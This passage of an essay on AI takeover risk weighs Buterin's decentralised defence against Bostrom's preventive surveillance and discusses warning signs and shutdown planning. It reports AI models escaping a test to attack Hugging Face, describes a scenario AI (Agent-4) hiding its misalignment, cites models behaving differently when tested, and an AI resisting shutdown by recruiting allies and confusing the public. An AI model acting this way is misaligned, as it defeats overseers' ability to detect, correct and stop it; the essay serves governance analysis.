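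Both men agree that more time would ease this problem. Buterin wants to slow down superintelligence, probably through a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware, and thinks it would be safer if it arrived in ten years rather than three. The AI Futures Project has moved closer to his position on spreading power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's July 2026 plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, force AI companies to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

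### Bostrom's case for preventive control

Buterin wants defenders to put more effort into protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less into hunting down attackers. The best-known argument for hunting down attackers comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one day people may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials.

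He argues that the present world is badly prepared for this. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, there is no dependable way to solve problems that need every state to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that someone will want to cause mass destruction. He suggests that if technology keeps advancing under those conditions, devastation becomes extremely likely at some point. Two of his remedies are preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone, and global governance strong enough to restrain states.

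Suppose a million people could destroy a city and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year, which makes one attempt a year on average. Police who stopped 90 percent of attempts would still let one through about every ten years, and would have to stop 99 percent to reduce that to one a century. They would have to act before each attack, since a response afterwards would not save the city. Bostrom therefore imagines everyone wearing a device that records them continuously, and software that checks the recordings for signs of danger. He doesn't recommend building this system, but argues that a black ball might leave no better choice.

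Such powers would be easy to abuse. A government that could watch everyone could also crush its opponents, who would have little hope of ever removing it. Bostrom recognises this danger and warns that even a system kept in reserve is risky, since someone may later decide to switch it on. The problem is worse in a covert AI takeover, because software would have to do most of the watching. Buterin argues that a powerful AI could take over such top-down defences and use them to attack. He also doubts that rival states would accept a single dominant power, since each would see the others' precautions as a threat.

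A single authority can also make an honest mistake. In *AI 2027*, the votes of six members of one committee are enough to doom everyone. If two of them had voted differently, a majority would have favoured stopping.

Dividing authority raises the risk of catastrophe when a single failure is enough to cause one, but lowers it when every defence would have to fail. If five companies could each release a catastrophic AI, and each has a 10 percent chance of misjudging its own, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is about 41 percent. A single regulator with the same error rate would have a 10 percent chance of failing. But if an attacker has to overcome five separate defences, and has a 50 percent chance of beating each, its chance of beating all five is about 3 percent. Bostrom's argument is about the first situation and Buterin's is about the second. Both calculations assume that failures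 are independent. Demski doubts this for AI, because companies that use similar methods and data may produce systems with similar faults.

Kokotajlo takes a position between them. He would rather give potential victims their own defences where possible, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because it isn't feasible to give everyone body armour. He thinks the same is true of superintelligence, so the most powerful AI systems have to be trustworthy, even if weaker ones are not. He wants something like the UN Security Council, which would be much weaker than a world government, to regulate AI development internationally. One reader replied that the council's five permanent members, including the two leading AI powers, can each veto its decisions.

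### Would smaller incidents give warning?

People would have more time to respond if less capable AI systems tried something similar first and failed. In July 2026, many people thought they had seen such a warning. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when the models broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate consequences were limited. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

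Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, wanted people to treat the Hugging Face incident as a warning not to make models smarter (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). OpenAI also called it a warning shot (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*). Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, objects that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted the models, which followed a logical path to an outside server. He thinks journalists and researchers accepted the industry's account of its own power too readily.

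Higgins may be right about the cause, but the incident revealed a serious weakness in containment. It is much weaker evidence of secret plans to gain power, because the models seem to have been looking for information they needed for the task OpenAI had set, and did so conspicuously enough for the victim to notice.

A patient AI would avoid dramatic acts, as Agent-4 and its successors do. In the scenario, people who had predicted disasters lose credibility when none occur, and everyone becomes more trusting with each quiet week. OpenBrain's attempts to fix Agent-4 also remove the warning signs without solving the problem. If this is realistic, incidents will come from AI systems that are bad at hiding rather than from the most dangerous ones.

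However, a system has to learn to hide well, and developers test many models along the way. Even Agent-4 gives itself away. I therefore expect some warning signs before an AI could take over, though not necessarily an incident that harms anyone. Signs from tests are easier to dispute than a real attack. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, cautions that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A clean test result may therefore be weak evidence that a system is safe.

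Christiano thinks the warnings have already begun. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that the previous few months had looked roughly as one might expect shortly before something very bad. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 percent than 1 percent. These are one expert's judgements, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes the path that worries Christiano as a far larger version of the Hugging Face incident. On this path, a company's internal AI agents take control of the company and then spread across the internet, which would leave less time than *AI 2027* does.

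A warning also has to change what people do, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that it would. He points out that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. After the Hugging Face incident, however, American senators from both parties began drafting a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, Semafor reported in September. In the scenario, people have only about four months between the first warning signs and the loss of control.

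### Preparing to stop an AI in time

Christiano told Patel that AI governance is probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong and respond appropriately. Governments could prepare for this much as they prepare for other emergencies. Kokotajlo testified to the US Senate's subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project. A report by the think tank IFP, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, concludes that some preparation is justified even though nobody knows how much automated research will speed up AI. One reason it gives is that an unprepared government might respond to a crisis with badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

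Laws could help by forcing companies to reveal problems early. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to manage risks and carry out continuing assessments. It would apply before a model's public release, which matters because OpenBrain loses control of models that only its own staff and the government can use. Senator Ted Cruz described the Senate bill as covering catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which might not include an AI that simply gains influence.

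Someone would still have to decide when to stop a suspicious model. The rule for disconnecting a company's computers applies here too: pausing makes sense if the chance that the AI is misaligned is greater than C/(B + C), where C is the harm done by a needless pause and B is the harm a pause would prevent. If losing the lead to China would be a quarter as bad as an AI takeover, the committee should pause once that chance exceeds 20 percent. If it would be a hundredth as bad, the threshold is about 1 percent. OpenBrain's committee had only circumstantial evidence and thought a pause would be very harmful, so its vote against pausing was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

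Governments can lower C beforehand. If the United States and China had already agreed on how to pause together, neither would fall behind by stopping. Christiano also wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligent model halfway through its development, and the American companies could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw the development going wrong.

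An order to shut down an AI must also work. In *AI 2027*, officials plan an emergency shutdown system for data centres, but nobody uses it while it could still help. Christiano warns that an AI resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and confuse the public about whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. Officials would therefore need to decide in advance who can order a shutdown and on what evidence. They would also need a way to explain the shutdown to the public that doesn't depend on the AI being shut down.
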